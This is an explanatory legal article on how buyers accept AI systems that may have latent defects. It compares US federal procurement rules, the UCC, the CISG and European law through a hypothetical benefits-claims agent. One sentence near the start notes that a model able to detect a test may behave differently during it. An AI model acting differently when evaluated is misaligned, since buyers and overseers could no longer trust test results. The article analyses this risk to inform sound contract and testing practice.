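# Accepting an AI System Whose Defects May Be Latent

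## What does a buyer do when it accepts a system?

In contract law, a buyer accepts a system when it takes what the seller has delivered as performance of the contract, for example by signing a form once the tests have passed. From then on the buyer usually owes the price, can no longer reject the system, and must prove any fault it complains of. Most legal regimes make an exception for latent defects, which are faults that existed at acceptance and that a reasonable inspection would not have found. Lawyers developed that exception for things like trucks, buildings and machine parts. It is harder to apply to AI systems, because some of their behaviour appears only in circumstances that nobody tested, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently during it.

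In a hypothetical example, a public agency pays $4 million for an AI agent to sort benefit claims. The agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks by itself. In the acceptance test it handles 3,000 cases without a serious error, and the agency accepts it on 1 March. It then handles a million claims a year, so by early on its second day of work it has handled more cases than the test included.

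The rules that apply depend on who the buyer is and where it is. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that American states enact as their own law, and its Article 2 governs sales of goods. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR, governs purchases by US federal agencies. The German Civil Code has a chapter on the "contract to produce a work", under which a contractor owes the customer a result. The FAR is being rewritten. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), virtually all agencies have adopted the rewritten text as a deviation from the standing regulation. By late September 2026, the FAR Council had begun eight of the 12 formal rulemakings that are to replace the old text permanently.

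### Acceptance, delivery and going live

Lawyers use "acceptance" for two events. The first is accepting an offer, which creates a contract. The second is accepting performance, which happens later, sometimes by years, when the seller presents what it promised and the buyer takes it as what the contract called for. Everything that follows concerns acceptance of performance.

Part 46 of the rewritten federal text, *FAR Overhaul*, defines acceptance as the act by which an authorised government representative takes ownership of supplies that the contractor has presented, or approves particular services that it has already performed, as fulfilling all or part of the contract. By accepting, the representative also acknowledges that the supplies or services meet the contract's quality and quantity requirements. German lawyers describe a similar act, in which the customer physically takes the work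 and approves it as essentially what the contract required.

That approval distinguishes acceptance from delivery, payment and the transfer of title, or ownership. Delivery is a handover, and under the US federal rules acceptance may come before, at or after delivery, depending on the contract. Payment can also come before acceptance. Section 632a of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, allows a contractor to demand part payments for work already done, but until acceptance the contractor still has to prove that the work matches the contract. Ownership passes to the US government on formal acceptance, wherever the supplies are, unless the contract sets an earlier transfer.

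Going live is an operational decision, so the benefits agency could run the agent on real claims for a month's trial without accepting it. A careful contract would say that trial use is not acceptance, because without such a term it might be. The agency's staff also need to know who has the power to accept. In a federal purchase, the contracting officer is responsible for acceptance. If that responsibility has been assigned to another office, acceptance by that office binds the government. An engineer's email telling the seller that the agent works well is probably not acceptance.

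### Signature, use and silence

The clearest way for a buyer to accept a system is to say so. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-606*, which enacts the Code's rule in that state, a buyer accepts goods when, after a reasonable opportunity to inspect them, it tells the seller that they conform or that it will keep them even though they don't. A federal agency ordinarily signs an acceptance certificate on an inspection or receiving report, usually only after finishing its quality checks.

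A buyer can also accept goods through its conduct. Section 2-606 treats "any act inconsistent with the seller's ownership" as acceptance, though an act that wrongs the seller counts only if the seller ratifies it. Reselling the goods is a clear example. Running an agent on live claims for half a year seems to be another, although the wording fits poorly where the seller licensed the software and never meant to transfer ownership. Under the same section, a buyer that accepts part of a "commercial unit" has accepted the entire unit. If the agent is one unit, the agency could not keep the agent's handling of housing claims and reject its handling of disability claims.

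Then there is silence. Under section 2-606 a buyer that fails to make an effective rejection has accepted, once it has had a reasonable opportunity to inspect. *FAR Overhaul* instructs contracting officers to send rejection notices promptly, and with reasons, because the law may otherwise imply acceptance from the delay. Lawyers call this deemed acceptance, and the German version is the most exact. Under section 640, a contractor that has completed the work may set the customer a reasonable period for accepting it. The work then counts as accepted unless the customer refuses within the period and cites at least one defect. (A consumer must also have had a written warning of this consequence.)

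This requirement is easier to meet for a buyer of ordinary machinery, who needs to name only one fault before the deadline to avoid being treated as having accepted. A buyer of an AI system may suspect trouble but have found no defect to cite, and it is then treated as having accepted when the deadline passes. A German customer also can't withhold acceptance until it feels sure, because Section 640 obliges it to accept work that meets the contract and bars it from refusing over trivial defects. Under federal policy, by contrast, the contracting officer should reject anything that does not conform "in all respects", though exceptions are allowed. If the agency's 3,000 test cases had revealed only a few small errors, a German customer might have had to accept the system, while a federal buyer would have had a choice.

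### What changes on 1 March

When a buyer accepts a system, the price falls due. Section 2-607 of the Code, *Effect of acceptance; notice of breach; burden of establishing breach after acceptance* in the Vermont Statutes Online, requires the buyer to pay the contract rate for any goods it accepts. In Germany payment is also due on acceptance, and interest runs from then unless the parties have deferred payment. A German customer that can still demand repair of a defect may withhold a reasonable part of the price, usually twice the cost of the repair. The agency therefore loses much of its bargaining power on 1 March. After that date it can no longer refuse to pay just because the system does not conform, and needs a ground for withholding money or getting it back.

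Under section 2-607, a buyer that accepts goods also loses the right to reject them, which means refusing them and leaving them with the seller. Acceptance does not by itself take away the buyer's other remedies for non-conformity, so the buyer may still have a claim for damages. Federal contracts often limit the buyer further. In a dispute over army trucks, the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals (ASBCA) quoted a clause making acceptance "conclusive" except for latent defects, fraud, or gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or as the contract otherwise provided.

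Acceptance also shifts the burden of proof, which is perhaps its most serious effect for a buyer of AI. Under section 2-607, the buyer must prove any breach in goods it has accepted. Suppose the agency and the seller disagree about whether the agent conforms. On 28 February, before acceptance, the seller would normally have to show that it does. On 2 March, after acceptance, the agency has to show that it does not. A buyer with a cracked axle has the evidence in its own yard, but the useful evidence about an AI agent may include the exact model version, its training history and the logs of earlier tests, and the seller or someone further up the supply chain may hold much of it.

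Acceptance also sets time limits on the buyer's claims. Under the Code, a buyer must notify the seller of a breach within a reasonable time after it discovers or should have discovered the breach, or lose every remedy. German limitation periods of two years for work on a thing and five years for buildings begin on acceptance. A warranty in a federal contract should give the government a stated period after acceptance, or some other defined limit, to demand correction.

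In many contracts, the risk of accidental loss also passes to the buyer. A German contractor bears this risk until acceptance. In a federal purchase where the seller is responsible for getting the supplies to their destination, the risk passes on acceptance or on delivery there, whichever is later. The transfer matters a good deal for physical goods such as a truck, which could burn in a depot, but very little for software that the seller can copy again.

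A buyer that knows of a defect when it accepts gives up more rights. Under the Code, it cannot later revoke its acceptance because of that defect unless it reasonably assumed that the seller would fix it in time. A German customer that knowingly accepts defective work without reserving its rights at acceptance can no longer demand repair, repair the work itself at the contractor's expense, rescind the contract or reduce the price. It keeps only its claim to damages or wasted expenses. Federal buyers have a formal middle course, conditional acceptance, which requires the contractor to correct or complete the work by a set date. The agency should generally withhold at least enough money to cover the estimated cost of correction and the related profit.

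### Goods, services and licences

Whether these rules cover the benefits agent depends partly on what the agency has bought. It may have bought a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. It may have bought the surrounding software, which includes the model's standing instructions, the databases it can search, the filters on its answers and the screens that caseworkers use. Or it may have bought access over a network, in which case it receives no copy of anything and sends each claim to someone else's computers to get a result back. Many purchases combine these.

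The seller is whoever contracts with the buyer, and the developer is the organisation that trained the underlying model. One company can be both, but the agency's seller could also be a consultancy that wrote the claims software and pays a developer for every query. The agency would then accept the system from the consultancy and might have no contract with the developer.

Whether Article 2 covers such deals is disputed. Its acceptance rules refer only to "goods", and one of them depends on the seller's ownership. The practical case for including software is that a buyer of a standard program pays for a finished copy much as it would pay for a machine and needs the same rules about inspection and defects. It would also be odd if the law changed because the copy was downloaded instead of delivered on a disk. The case against is that most software comes under a licence, which permits use without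 transferring ownership, and that buying software written to order is largely buying labour. Hosted access fits even less well, because the buyer never holds anything it could return. American courts have often treated packaged software as goods, and where a contract mixes goods and services they commonly ask which predominates. They have been more reluctant to treat access over a network as goods. On that approach, weights installed on the agency's own servers have a fair chance of counting as goods, while a pay-per-query service has a poor one.

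If Article 2 does not apply, the agency relies on the acceptance clause in its contract and on general contract law, though a judge may apply the Code's rules by analogy. This is a strong reason to write the clause carefully. Whether Article 2 applies is less of a concern for a federal agency because Part 46 covers both supplies and services.

German acceptance rules also cover more kinds of contract. Under section 631, the subject of a contract to produce a work can be a thing or "another result to be achieved by work or by a service". *Werkvertragliche Abnahme*, a German seminar paper from 2016, puts the great majority of IT industry contracts in this class, so the acceptance rules of section 640 would apply to them. A seminar paper is weak authority, and this one predates the present market in hosted models. The German rule on deemed acceptance depends on completion, and a subscription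 to a model has no obvious moment of completion. Classification can also change the time limit. Work on a "thing" has a two-year period that starts on acceptance. Results that fit neither that class nor the one for buildings fall under the regular limitation period, which section 634a does not tie to acceptance.

### Patent and latent defects

A system is defective if it does not conform to the contract, and a buyer's dislike of an output is not enough. If the agency's contract allows one claim in a hundred to be sorted wrongly, a single wrongly sorted claim is not a breach. Under German law, if the parties have not agreed on the qualities of the work, it must suit the use envisaged in the contract. If the contract envisages no particular use, the work must suit the customary use and have the quality a customer may expect of such work. These default tests will often apply to AI contracts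 with thin specifications.

US federal procurement rules divide the defects that exist at acceptance into two classes. A latent defect is one that a reasonable inspection cannot discover. *FAR Overhaul* defines a patent defect as any defect that exists at acceptance "and is not a latent defect". A fault introduced after acceptance, for example by a botched update, belongs to neither class.

A defect is latent only if a reasonable inspection would have missed it, so an obvious fault is still patent when an agency skips its tests. The law firm Cohen Seglias collects rulings that apply this test. In *Royson Engineering* (1973) the board held a defect patent because the government could have discovered it "without undue effort". The buyer's actual knowledge also settles the question in the seller's favour. In *Hercules Engineering* (1959) the board held that a defect the government knew of before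 acceptance could not be latent, even if a reasonable inspection might have missed it.

Suppose the agent misreads the date of birth on one application in ten. A test of 3,000 ordinary cases would almost certainly expose that, so the defect is patent. Now suppose the agent makes mistakes only on a rare combination of pension, disability and foreign residence that no sensible test plan would have included. That may be a latent defect, if it is a defect at all and already existed on 1 March.

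How hard the agency should have looked depends on the purchase. Section 12.402 of the regulation, which SamSearch, a vendor of contracting software, reproduced in April 2026, covers commercial products and services. The standard acceptance paragraph for these assumes that the government will rely on the contractor's assurances that the product conforms, and it generally suits simple purchases. For complex products, or ones in critical applications, the contracting officer has to add other inspection procedures and make sure that they and the later remedies protect the government. (According to Wiley Rein, the FAR Council proposed new text for this part of the regulation in September 2026.) *FAR Overhaul* describes complex items as having qualities "not wholly visible in the end item", which the parties must establish progressively through measurements, tests and controls. An agent that decides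 who waits for a benefit payment seems to need this heavier inspection. Heavier inspection costs more, though, and the more thorough the examination the contract calls for, the more faults a seller can later say the agency should have found.

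## Which defects can be raised after acceptance, and for how long?

In October, seven months after accepting the claims agent, the benefits agency discovers that the agent has been refusing people who have a pension, a disability and a period of residence abroad. No test case had that combination. Assume for now that these refusals breach the contract and that the fault was already in the system on 1 March. The agency's remedies depend on the law that governs its purchase. Under the standard federal supply clause, the agency has no claim unless the fault fits one of a few exceptions. Under American sales law, it could still claim damages but would find it hard to return the system. Under German commercial law or the international sales convention, it could lose nearly all its remedies if it complained too late.

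### The federal rule and its exceptions

Fixed-price federal supply contracts above a set value include a standard inspection clause, the FAR's *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996). It makes acceptance conclusive, in the same terms as the clause in the army trucks dispute, except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud and anything else the contract provides. Outside those exceptions, a federal buyer that has accepted goods can no longer return them or claim damages over their quality.

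The leading statement of the latent-defect exception is *Herley Industries* (1971), which Cohen Seglias' *Latent Defects* quotes. The ASBCA required the government to prove that the defect existed at final acceptance, that it was hidden "from knowledge as well as sight", and that reasonable care would not have revealed it. The defect was in the composition of a metal, and the board held it patent because the government had a metal-testing laboratory at hand. The inspection clause gives the government no general duty to test for the contractor's benefit. An agency may therefore skip its tests without breaching the contract, but without a warranty it will probably have no remedy for defects those tests would have revealed.

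Boards applying *Herley* ask what test would have exposed the fault and whether the government should reasonably have run it. If the contract specifies the test, the seller usually wins, as in *Stewart Avionics* (1975). *Kaminer Construction* (1973) was an exception. Sixteen of the structure's 11,967 bolts were undersized, and the torque-wrench check specified in the contract would easily have found them. But the board thought a visual inspection reasonable in the circumstances and held the defect latent, and the Court of Claims upheld the decision. In *Cross Aero* (1971), by contrast, the board held that wrong dimensions in 385 pins were patent, because a full check or a random sample could have found them.

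Some defects appear only after long use. In *Keco Industries* (1971), the defects were in sealed clutch assemblies, and in many cases the government could have found them only by running the clutches past their required 500-hour service life until they failed. The board did not expect the government to run a test that destroyed the product, and it held that the defects were latent. The Interior Department's board reached a similar result in *General Electric* (1965), where metal fatigue appeared only after the unit had been in operation. These precedents help the benefits agency, although it is harder to decide how much testing a buyer should do on an AI system than on a clutch.

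The contract and the seller's statements also affect how much inspection the boards expect. *Geranco Manufacturing* (1968) concerned 456 steam cleaners, built to government specifications for $347,268.89. The contracting officer argued that normal inspection did not involve taking a cleaner apart. The board agreed that this might be true of a few cleaners bought off the shelf, but presumed that a government that specifies materials has some way of checking them. An agency that writes a detailed specification for its AI agent may therefore be raising the standard for its own inspection. Assurances from the seller lower the standard. In *Jung Ah Industrial* (1978), the government had a laboratory that could have tested whether wall panels were fire-resistant, but the contractor had given assurances on the invoice and orally. The board held that the government had acted reasonably in not testing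 the panels.

If the agency proves an exception, the FAR clause lets it require the contractor either to correct or replace the supplies at no extra cost or to repay an equitable part of the price. If the contractor fails to act, and does not correct that failure within ten days of a notice specifying it, the agency can have someone else make the repair and charge the contractor. This remedy is less useful for a proprietary model, because an outside firm cannot retrain weights it doesn't have. The agency would probably have to buy a substitute and charge the contractor for the difference.

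### Losing the claim by delay

*Appeal of Raytheon Company* (Administrative Judge Melnick, 2020) concerned thermal sights that the US Army had bought for armoured vehicles it meant to resell to the Saudi military. Raytheon proposed a two-year warranty. The government asked for a price on a shorter one, then declined to buy any warranty. It settled for a cheaper procedure that required Raytheon to investigate reported failures and propose corrective action, but not to repair or replace anything at its own expense.

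The government accepted the last sights in July 2013. General Dynamics, which built the vehicles, issued 73 failure reports between February 2012 and October 2015, on faults ranging from scratches and missing hardware to failed transistors. In December 2017 a contracting officer wrote to Raytheon complaining of "multiple quality issues" and late delivery. The government issued a final decision demanding $6.3 million in August 2018. It argued that the faults were latent because installers had found them only when fitting the sights, and that sending sights back to Raytheon had revoked its acceptance.

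The board rejected the quality claim without a trial. With no warranty to rely on, the government had to prove facts that overcame its own acceptance. Its evidence was a statement from a contracting officer who had taken the post in 2018 and showed no first-hand knowledge of the returns. In any case, sending a sight back under the reporting procedure only asked Raytheon to investigate. No letter or report had told Raytheon that the government was revoking acceptance because of latent defects. Even if the later letters were a clumsy attempt to revoke, Melnick held, they came too late for faults discovered between 2012 and 2015. The board therefore never decided whether any of the faults was latent. (The claim for late delivery of 132 sights survived, because a buyer that accepts late goods can still seek the costs of the delay.)

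A support ticket about an AI agent is much like one of those failure reports. The benefits agency could file hundreds of tickets and receive an analysis of each without revoking its acceptance. To revoke it, the agency needs to send a notice that names the defect, identifies the contract requirement it breaches, and states that the agency is revoking its acceptance because the defect was latent.

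The buyer also needs to send that notice soon. *Appeal of Standbuy Distributors, Inc* (McIlmail, 2021) applied the *Raytheon* rule to laser range finders. The Defense Logistics Agency had ordered one Bushnell model and received another. By 5 November 2018, the agency knew, or had reason to know, that the seller was supplying the wrong part. It revoked acceptance of 111 range finders on 24 January 2020, after trying to accommodate the seller and waiting for the Navy's engineers to decide whether the substitute was acceptable. The board counted those months against the agency, held the revocation untimely, and rejected a demand for $49,096.65. The ruling is awkward for a buyer of AI, which may need months of expert work to learn why an agent fails. It is safer to send notice based on evidence of the failure and continue investigating afterwards.

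Sending a notice is separate from bringing a claim. Under the Contract Disputes Act, the government generally has six years to submit a claim, starting when it knew or should have known of the events that made the contractor liable. The government could therefore still bring a claim over a defect that nobody could have discovered for a decade, though by then it would be hard to prove that the defect existed at acceptance.

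### Acceptance induced by a gross mistake

A federal buyer can sometimes reopen acceptance over a defect that was not hidden. In *Bar Ray Products, Inc. v. the United States* (Court of Claims, 1964), the contractor had supplied portable tray sets for developing photographs in the field. The specifications required each set to cool water from 100°F to 68°F in an hour and a half, in surroundings at 130°F. The government's inspector, a chemist and pharmacist who normally dealt with medical supplies, watched a test at room temperature with tap water in the trays. The contractor's plant manager, whom he knew only as "Dutch", told him that this was how the test was to be done. When the inspector noticed obvious departures from the specifications, the manager falsely told him that the contracting officer had approved them.

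The government found defects about eight months later and spent years negotiating. In a 1956 test, the water cooled to 76°F in surroundings of only 100°F. In December 1957, nearly four years after delivery, the contracting officer ruled that a gross mistake indicative of fraud had induced the acceptance, and demanded the price back. The court upheld that decision on the condition that the government offer to return the sets.

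The fault could hardly have been latent, because the test in the specifications would have exposed it. The government won because the manager's false statements had led the inspector to accept based on the wrong test. It had also complained promptly and repeatedly, whereas in *Raytheon* it had let years pass. An AI seller that chose unusually easy claims for an acceptance test and told the agency that they met the specification might face the same argument.

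### Commercial products and work by the hour

An agent that the seller also offers to other customers would probably count as a commercial product or service. The standard clause for those, the FAR's *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), does not make acceptance conclusive and has no latent-defect test. The government must use its post-acceptance rights within a reasonable time after it discovered or should have discovered the defect, and before the item's condition changes substantially for any reason other than the defect. It can require the seller to repair or replace the item, or to perform the service again. If none of these will work, it can seek a price reduction.

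This is more lenient toward the agency than the supply clause, at least as written. A careless inspection does not bar the claim, but it may make the time limit start earlier. The condition about substantial change could cause trouble if the agency has retrained or reconfigured the model since 1 March.

Agencies also buy custom AI work by the hour, under an alternative version of the FAR clause with a much stricter time limit. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the law presumes that the government has accepted work 60 days after delivery. The government may demand correction for up to six months after accepting the last delivery, and it pays for the correction at the hourly rate less the contractor's profit, which the clause sets at 10 per cent by default. After six months the contractor has no duty to correct even a hidden fault, except in cases of fraud, bad faith, wilful misconduct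 or knowingly keeping careless staff. If the benefits agent was the last delivery under such a contract, the agency's right to demand correction expired on 1 September, a month before it found the fault.

### What the FAR rewrite has changed

The rewrite has so far kept the latent-defect exception. Under *FAR Overhaul*, contracting officers must still use the 52.246-2 clause in larger fixed-price supply contracts, and warranties must not limit the government's inspection rights over latent defects, fraud or gross mistakes. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026) applied the rewritten text to defence contracts from 1 February 2026.

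The formal rulemaking has not yet reached Part 46. The part was missing from the first batch of proposed rules, which the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy listed in summer 2026, and from the September batch that Wiley Rein described. The September batch did include Part 12 and the related clauses for commercial purchases, and comments on those closed on 19 October. The rules for commercial AI products may therefore change before those for other supplies.

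The rewritten defence rules also require the officer to notify the contractor and request a free repair when a non-conformity discovered after acceptance seems to be the contractor's fault and the government has no warranty or other remedy left. The contractor can refuse, whereas a warranty would have given the government a right to the repair. A warranty generally covers all defects discovered in the warranty period, so the buyer need not prove that the defect was hidden. *FAR Overhaul* lists "difficulty in detecting defects before acceptance" among the factors for deciding whether to buy a warranty, which is a good argument for buying one with an AI system.

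### American sales law

A private company or a state agency that bought the same system as goods would rely on Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code. Before acceptance, a buyer can generally reject goods that fail to conform in any respect. Afterwards it can only revoke its acceptance, and section 2-608 sets several conditions for that.

The non-conformity must substantially impair the value of the goods to the particular buyer. If the agent mishandles one claim in 5,000, it mishandles about 200 of the million claims it processes each year. A seller would call this a minor defect in a working system. The agency would reply that a benefits office can't use a system that unlawfully refuses disabled people, however few. The focus on value to the particular buyer helps the agency, though courts still look for objective evidence of the harm.

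The buyer must also explain why it accepted. It may have known of the fault and reasonably assumed that the seller would cure it, but the seller didn't do so in time. Or it may have accepted without discovering the fault, either because the fault was hard to discover or because of the seller's assurances. "Difficulty of discovery" is easier to show than what *Herley* requires, which is that reasonable care could not have revealed the defect. A buyer that relied on the seller's assurances may succeed even if a more suspicious buyer would have found the fault.

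The buyer must also revoke within a reasonable time after it discovered, or should have discovered, the ground for revocation, and before the condition of the goods changes substantially for any reason other than their own defects. American courts often give a buyer extra time while the seller is trying to repair the goods. The revocation takes effect only when the buyer notifies the seller.

A buyer that properly revokes acceptance has the same rights as if it had rejected the goods. It can recover what it has paid, buy a substitute and claim damages. It should also stop using the goods, which is difficult for an agency with a million claims a year and no other way to sort them. Many courts excuse continued use if it is reasonable, but the agency would be wise to explain in its notice why it can't switch the agent off at once.

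If revocation fails, the buyer keeps the goods and can claim damages if it gave the notice of breach required by section 2-607. Under section 2-714, damages are normally the difference between the value of the goods as accepted and the value they would have had if they had conformed to the contract. That difference can exceed the price. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1982), a federal appeals court upheld damages of $201,826 on a computer system that had cost about $46,000, because a system with the promised functions would have been worth about $208,000. In a proper case, the buyer can also claim consequential losses.

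Section 2-725 sets the final limit by giving the buyer four years to sue. The period normally starts when the seller tenders delivery, whether or not the buyer knows of the breach. If the seller delivered the agent on 1 February and a defect first appears four and a half years later, the claim expired six months before the defect appeared. The parties can shorten the period to as little as one year but can't extend it in the original contract. The rule that the period starts at delivery has an exception for a warranty that explicitly extends to future performance, if the breach can't be discovered until that performance. A promise that the agent will sort 99 per cent of claims correctly for five years might qualify. Courts usually hold that a promise to repair does not.

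### The sales convention and European law

The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) applies to many business sales between countries unless the parties exclude it. The United States, Germany, France and Belgium have joined it, but the United Kingdom has not. Article 36 makes the seller liable for any lack of conformity that exists when risk passes to the buyer, rather than at acceptance, even if it becomes apparent only later. Latent defects are therefore covered without a special exception.

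The buyer can easily lose that protection. Article 38 requires it to examine the goods within as short a period as is practicable. Under Article 39, it must then notify the seller of the lack of conformity, specifying its nature, within a reasonable time after it discovered or ought to have discovered the problem. Courts in German-speaking countries have often treated about a month as a starting point. A buyer that misses the deadline normally loses every remedy, but if it has a reasonable excuse, Article 44 allows it to reduce the price or claim damages other than lost profit. Even with an excuse, the buyer must meet Article 39's outer limit of two years from the actual handover, unless that limit is inconsistent with a contractual guarantee period.

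German law is stricter still for sales between merchants. Section 377 of the Commercial Code requires the buyer to examine goods without undue delay after delivery, as far as practicable in the ordinary course of business, and to report any defect at once. If the buyer reports nothing, the law treats it as having approved the goods, unless the examination could not have revealed the defect. If such a defect appears later, the buyer must report it without undue delay, which courts often take to mean within days. Section 377 would usually not apply to a public agency, because it is not a merchant, but would apply to an insurance company that bought the same agent. Claims over goods generally expire two years after delivery, even if the defect is still hidden.

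French law gives a buyer much more time. Under Articles 1641 to 1649 of the Civil Code, the seller warrants against hidden defects that make the thing unfit for its intended use, or that reduce its usefulness so much that the buyer would not have bought it or would have paid less. The buyer must prove that the defect existed at the time of the sale, even if only in an undeveloped form. The buyer can then return the thing for a refund, or keep it and recover part of the price. The buyer also gets damages if the seller knew of the defect, and French courts presume that a professional seller did. The buyer has two years from discovering the defect to sue. In July 2023 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, confirmed an outer limit of 20 years from the sale.

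Belgian law built its older rules around acceptance more explicitly than French law did. Until the buyer accepts, it can complain that the seller delivered something other than what the contract promised. By accepting, the buyer approves any visible defects and gives up that complaint. It then has only the warranty against hidden defects, and must sue within a "short period" whose length the judge decides. Lawyers have long criticised this arrangement because the same fault can be seen as either a failure to deliver what was promised or a hidden defect, and the deadline depends on which it is. The reform of special contracts, drafted as Book 7 of the new Civil Code, would merge the two into a single duty to deliver conforming goods, so the buyer's rights would depend much less on acceptance.

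English law does not let a buyer revoke acceptance. Under the Sale of Goods Act 1979, a business buyer that has accepted goods can usually claim only damages, even for a serious latent defect. A buyer can accept goods merely by keeping them for more than a reasonable time. In *Bernstein v Pamson Motors* (1987), a new car's engine seized after three weeks and about 140 miles because a drop of sealant had entered the lubrication system. The judge held that the buyer had already lost the right to reject the car. Parliament amended the rules in 1994, and later courts have given buyers more time. A buyer has six years to sue from the date of the breach, which is usually the date of delivery. The extra time English statute allows for latent damage applies to negligence claims, not contract claims.

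| Regime | Test | Who proves it | Notice | Remedy | Final time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal supply clause | Latent defect, fraud or gross mistake amounting to fraud | Government | Revocation within a reasonable time after actual or possible discovery | Correction, replacement or part repayment | Six years after the claim accrues |
| US federal commercial clause | Failure to meet the contract | Government | Reasonable time after actual or possible discovery, before substantial change | Repair, replacement or price reduction | Six years after the claim accrues |
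| UCC, revocation | Substantial impairment, plus an expected cure, difficult discovery or seller's assurances | Buyer | Reasonable time, before substantial change | Refund and damages | Four years from tender of delivery |
| UCC, damages | Any breach | Buyer | Reasonable time after actual or possible discovery | Lost value and, in a proper case, consequential loss | Four years from tender of delivery |
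| CISG | Non-conformity when risk passes | Usually the buyer | Reasonable time, at most two years from handover | Repair, price reduction or damages; cancellation for fundamental breach | Set by the applicable limitation law |
| German commercial sale | Defect when risk passes | Usually the buyer | Without undue delay | Repair or replacement first, then cancellation, price reduction or damages | Usually two years from delivery |
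| France | Hidden and serious defect, present at the sale | Buyer | No separate duty; two years from discovery to sue | Refund or price reduction; damages if the seller knew | 20 years from the sale |
| Belgium, older rules | Hidden and serious defect, present at the sale | Buyer | No separate duty; a "short period" to sue | Refund or price reduction; damages if the seller knew | General ten-year limit |
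| England, business sale | Breach of an express or implied term | Buyer | No statutory duty | Damages | Six years from breach |

The French rules are probably the most favorable to the benefits agency, because the two-year period has only just begun with its discovery in October. If the same defect had appeared five years after delivery, a French buyer could still sue, while an American buyer under Article 2 and a German merchant would normally be out of time.

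### What the buyer already knew

A buyer usually can't complain of a defect that it knew about when it took the system. The federal rule and the Code depend on what the buyer knew at acceptance, whereas European rules often depend on what it knew earlier. Under Article 35 of the CISG, the seller is not liable for a lack of conformity that the buyer knew of, or could not have been unaware of, when it made the contract. Section 442 of the German Civil Code also depends on the buyer's knowledge at that time. French law gives no warranty against defects that the buyer could have seen for itself.

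Sellers commonly warn that an AI model can make mistakes, but a general warning probably does not count as knowledge of a particular defect. If it did, no buyer of a language model could ever claim for a wrong answer. Similarly, a car buyer who knows that engines sometimes fail does not know about the sealant in this one. The seller has a stronger case if its documents warned that the agent was unreliable on claims involving foreign residence, because the agency then had a reason to test those claims and may have knowingly accepted the weakness.

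Test logs create a similar difficulty. Suppose one of the 3,000 test cases produced a strange refusal, which an engineer noted but nobody investigated. The seller would argue that the agency knew of the defect, or at least should have discovered it before acceptance. The agency would answer that one unexplained output did not reveal the pattern. Courts could decide for either side, and whether the engineer's knowledge counts as the agency's may depend on the engineer's role. The agency can protect itself by listing every unexplained result on the acceptance certificate, reserving its rights over each, and getting the seller's written promise to investigate by a set date. Ignoring such results does not protect the agency, because in most of these regimes the law also counts what a buyer should have discovered.

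### Disclaimers, exclusive remedies and caps

A buyer who satisfies all these rules may still recover very little, because software contracts often exclude the warranty the buyer would rely on and limit what the buyer can claim for defects.

Under section 2-316 of the Code, a seller can exclude the implied warranty of merchantability, roughly a promise of ordinary quality, with a disclaimer that mentions merchantability and, if the contract is written, is conspicuous. Terms such as "as is" usually exclude all implied warranties. The agency would then have to find an express promise that the agent failed to meet. If the contract has no accuracy figure and no rule about foreign residence, there may be no defect in the legal sense, however badly the agent performs.

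Other terms leave the promise in place but limit the remedy. Section 2-719 allows the parties to make repair or replacement the buyer's only remedy. If that remedy fails of its essential purpose, for example because the seller can't get the system to work, the buyer regains its ordinary remedies, though not necessarily all of them. In an earlier appeal in *Chatlos* (1980), the court held that the repair remedy had failed but still enforced a separate term excluding consequential damages. For a buyer of hosted software, the only remedy may be a credit against next month's bill.

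The benefits agency's largest losses are likely to be consequential. Suppose it has to review 300,000 old decisions at $20 each, for a total of $6 million, and then defend lawsuits from people it wrongly refused. The defect may have reduced the value of the agent itself by only a few hundred thousand dollars. A term excluding consequential loss would probably limit the agency to recovering that smaller sum. If the contract instead capped liability at the $4 million price, the agency would still bear at least a third of the review costs.

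Federal buyers have only partial protection. Under the FAR clause for commercial products, the contractor warrants that items are merchantable and fit for the particular purpose described in the contract, but it is not liable for consequential damages from defects in accepted items unless an express warranty provides otherwise. The clause may also weaken the buyer's position by ranking software licence agreements attached to the contract above its own paragraphs on acceptance and warranty. On a plain reading, a licence that disclaims all warranties would override the promise of merchantability, so an agency should read the licence before relying on the clause. Other federal contracts may include a term that limits the contractor's liability for high-value items. Raytheon argued that under this term the Army had in effect insured itself against defects, but the board did not need to decide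 the point.

European courts are more willing to strike such terms down. French courts generally refuse to let a professional seller exclude liability for hidden defects unless the buyer is in the same trade. German law tightly restricts exclusions in standard terms, even between businesses. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 makes many of them enforceable only if they are reasonable, and the courts applied it to a public body's software in *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996). An error in software the council had bought to administer a local tax overstated the population by nearly 3,000 people, so the council set the tax too low. The contract capped the seller's liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because the seller was a large company with £50 million of insurance, and the Court of Appeal agreed. It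 reduced the damages to about £685,000 because the council could recover part of the loss from taxpayers the following year.

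## How does staged acceptance work, and how have faults passed through it?

The benefits agency accepted its agent in a single step and lost most of its bargaining power the same day. Buyers of large systems usually accept them in stages over several months. Each stage has its own test and payment, the tests become more like real work, and the buyer withholds part of the price until the end. Britain's Post Office bought its Horizon accounting system this way, and the Pentagon has done something similar with a computer upgrade for the F-35 fighter. Both buyers signed for systems they knew had serious faults.

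### From the factory test to the end of the warranty

A factory acceptance test takes place before delivery, on the seller's premises or, for software, on the seller's computers. The buyer's staff watch the system run against the specification. Under *FAR Overhaul*, federal agencies must inspect supplies at the source if, for example, the necessary instruments exist only there, or testing elsewhere would mean destroying the item. If an agency accepts supplies before they reach their destination, it can't inspect them again there for acceptance purposes, except to check for wrong quantities, damage in transit, and possible substitution or fraud.

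After installation, the buyer runs a site acceptance test to check whether the system works with the buyer's network, databases and security settings. Under Georgia DOAS's *State's Review and Acceptance of Contract Performance*, a rule from that state's purchasing department, a supplier is in breach if tests after delivery reveal a failure to meet the specifications.

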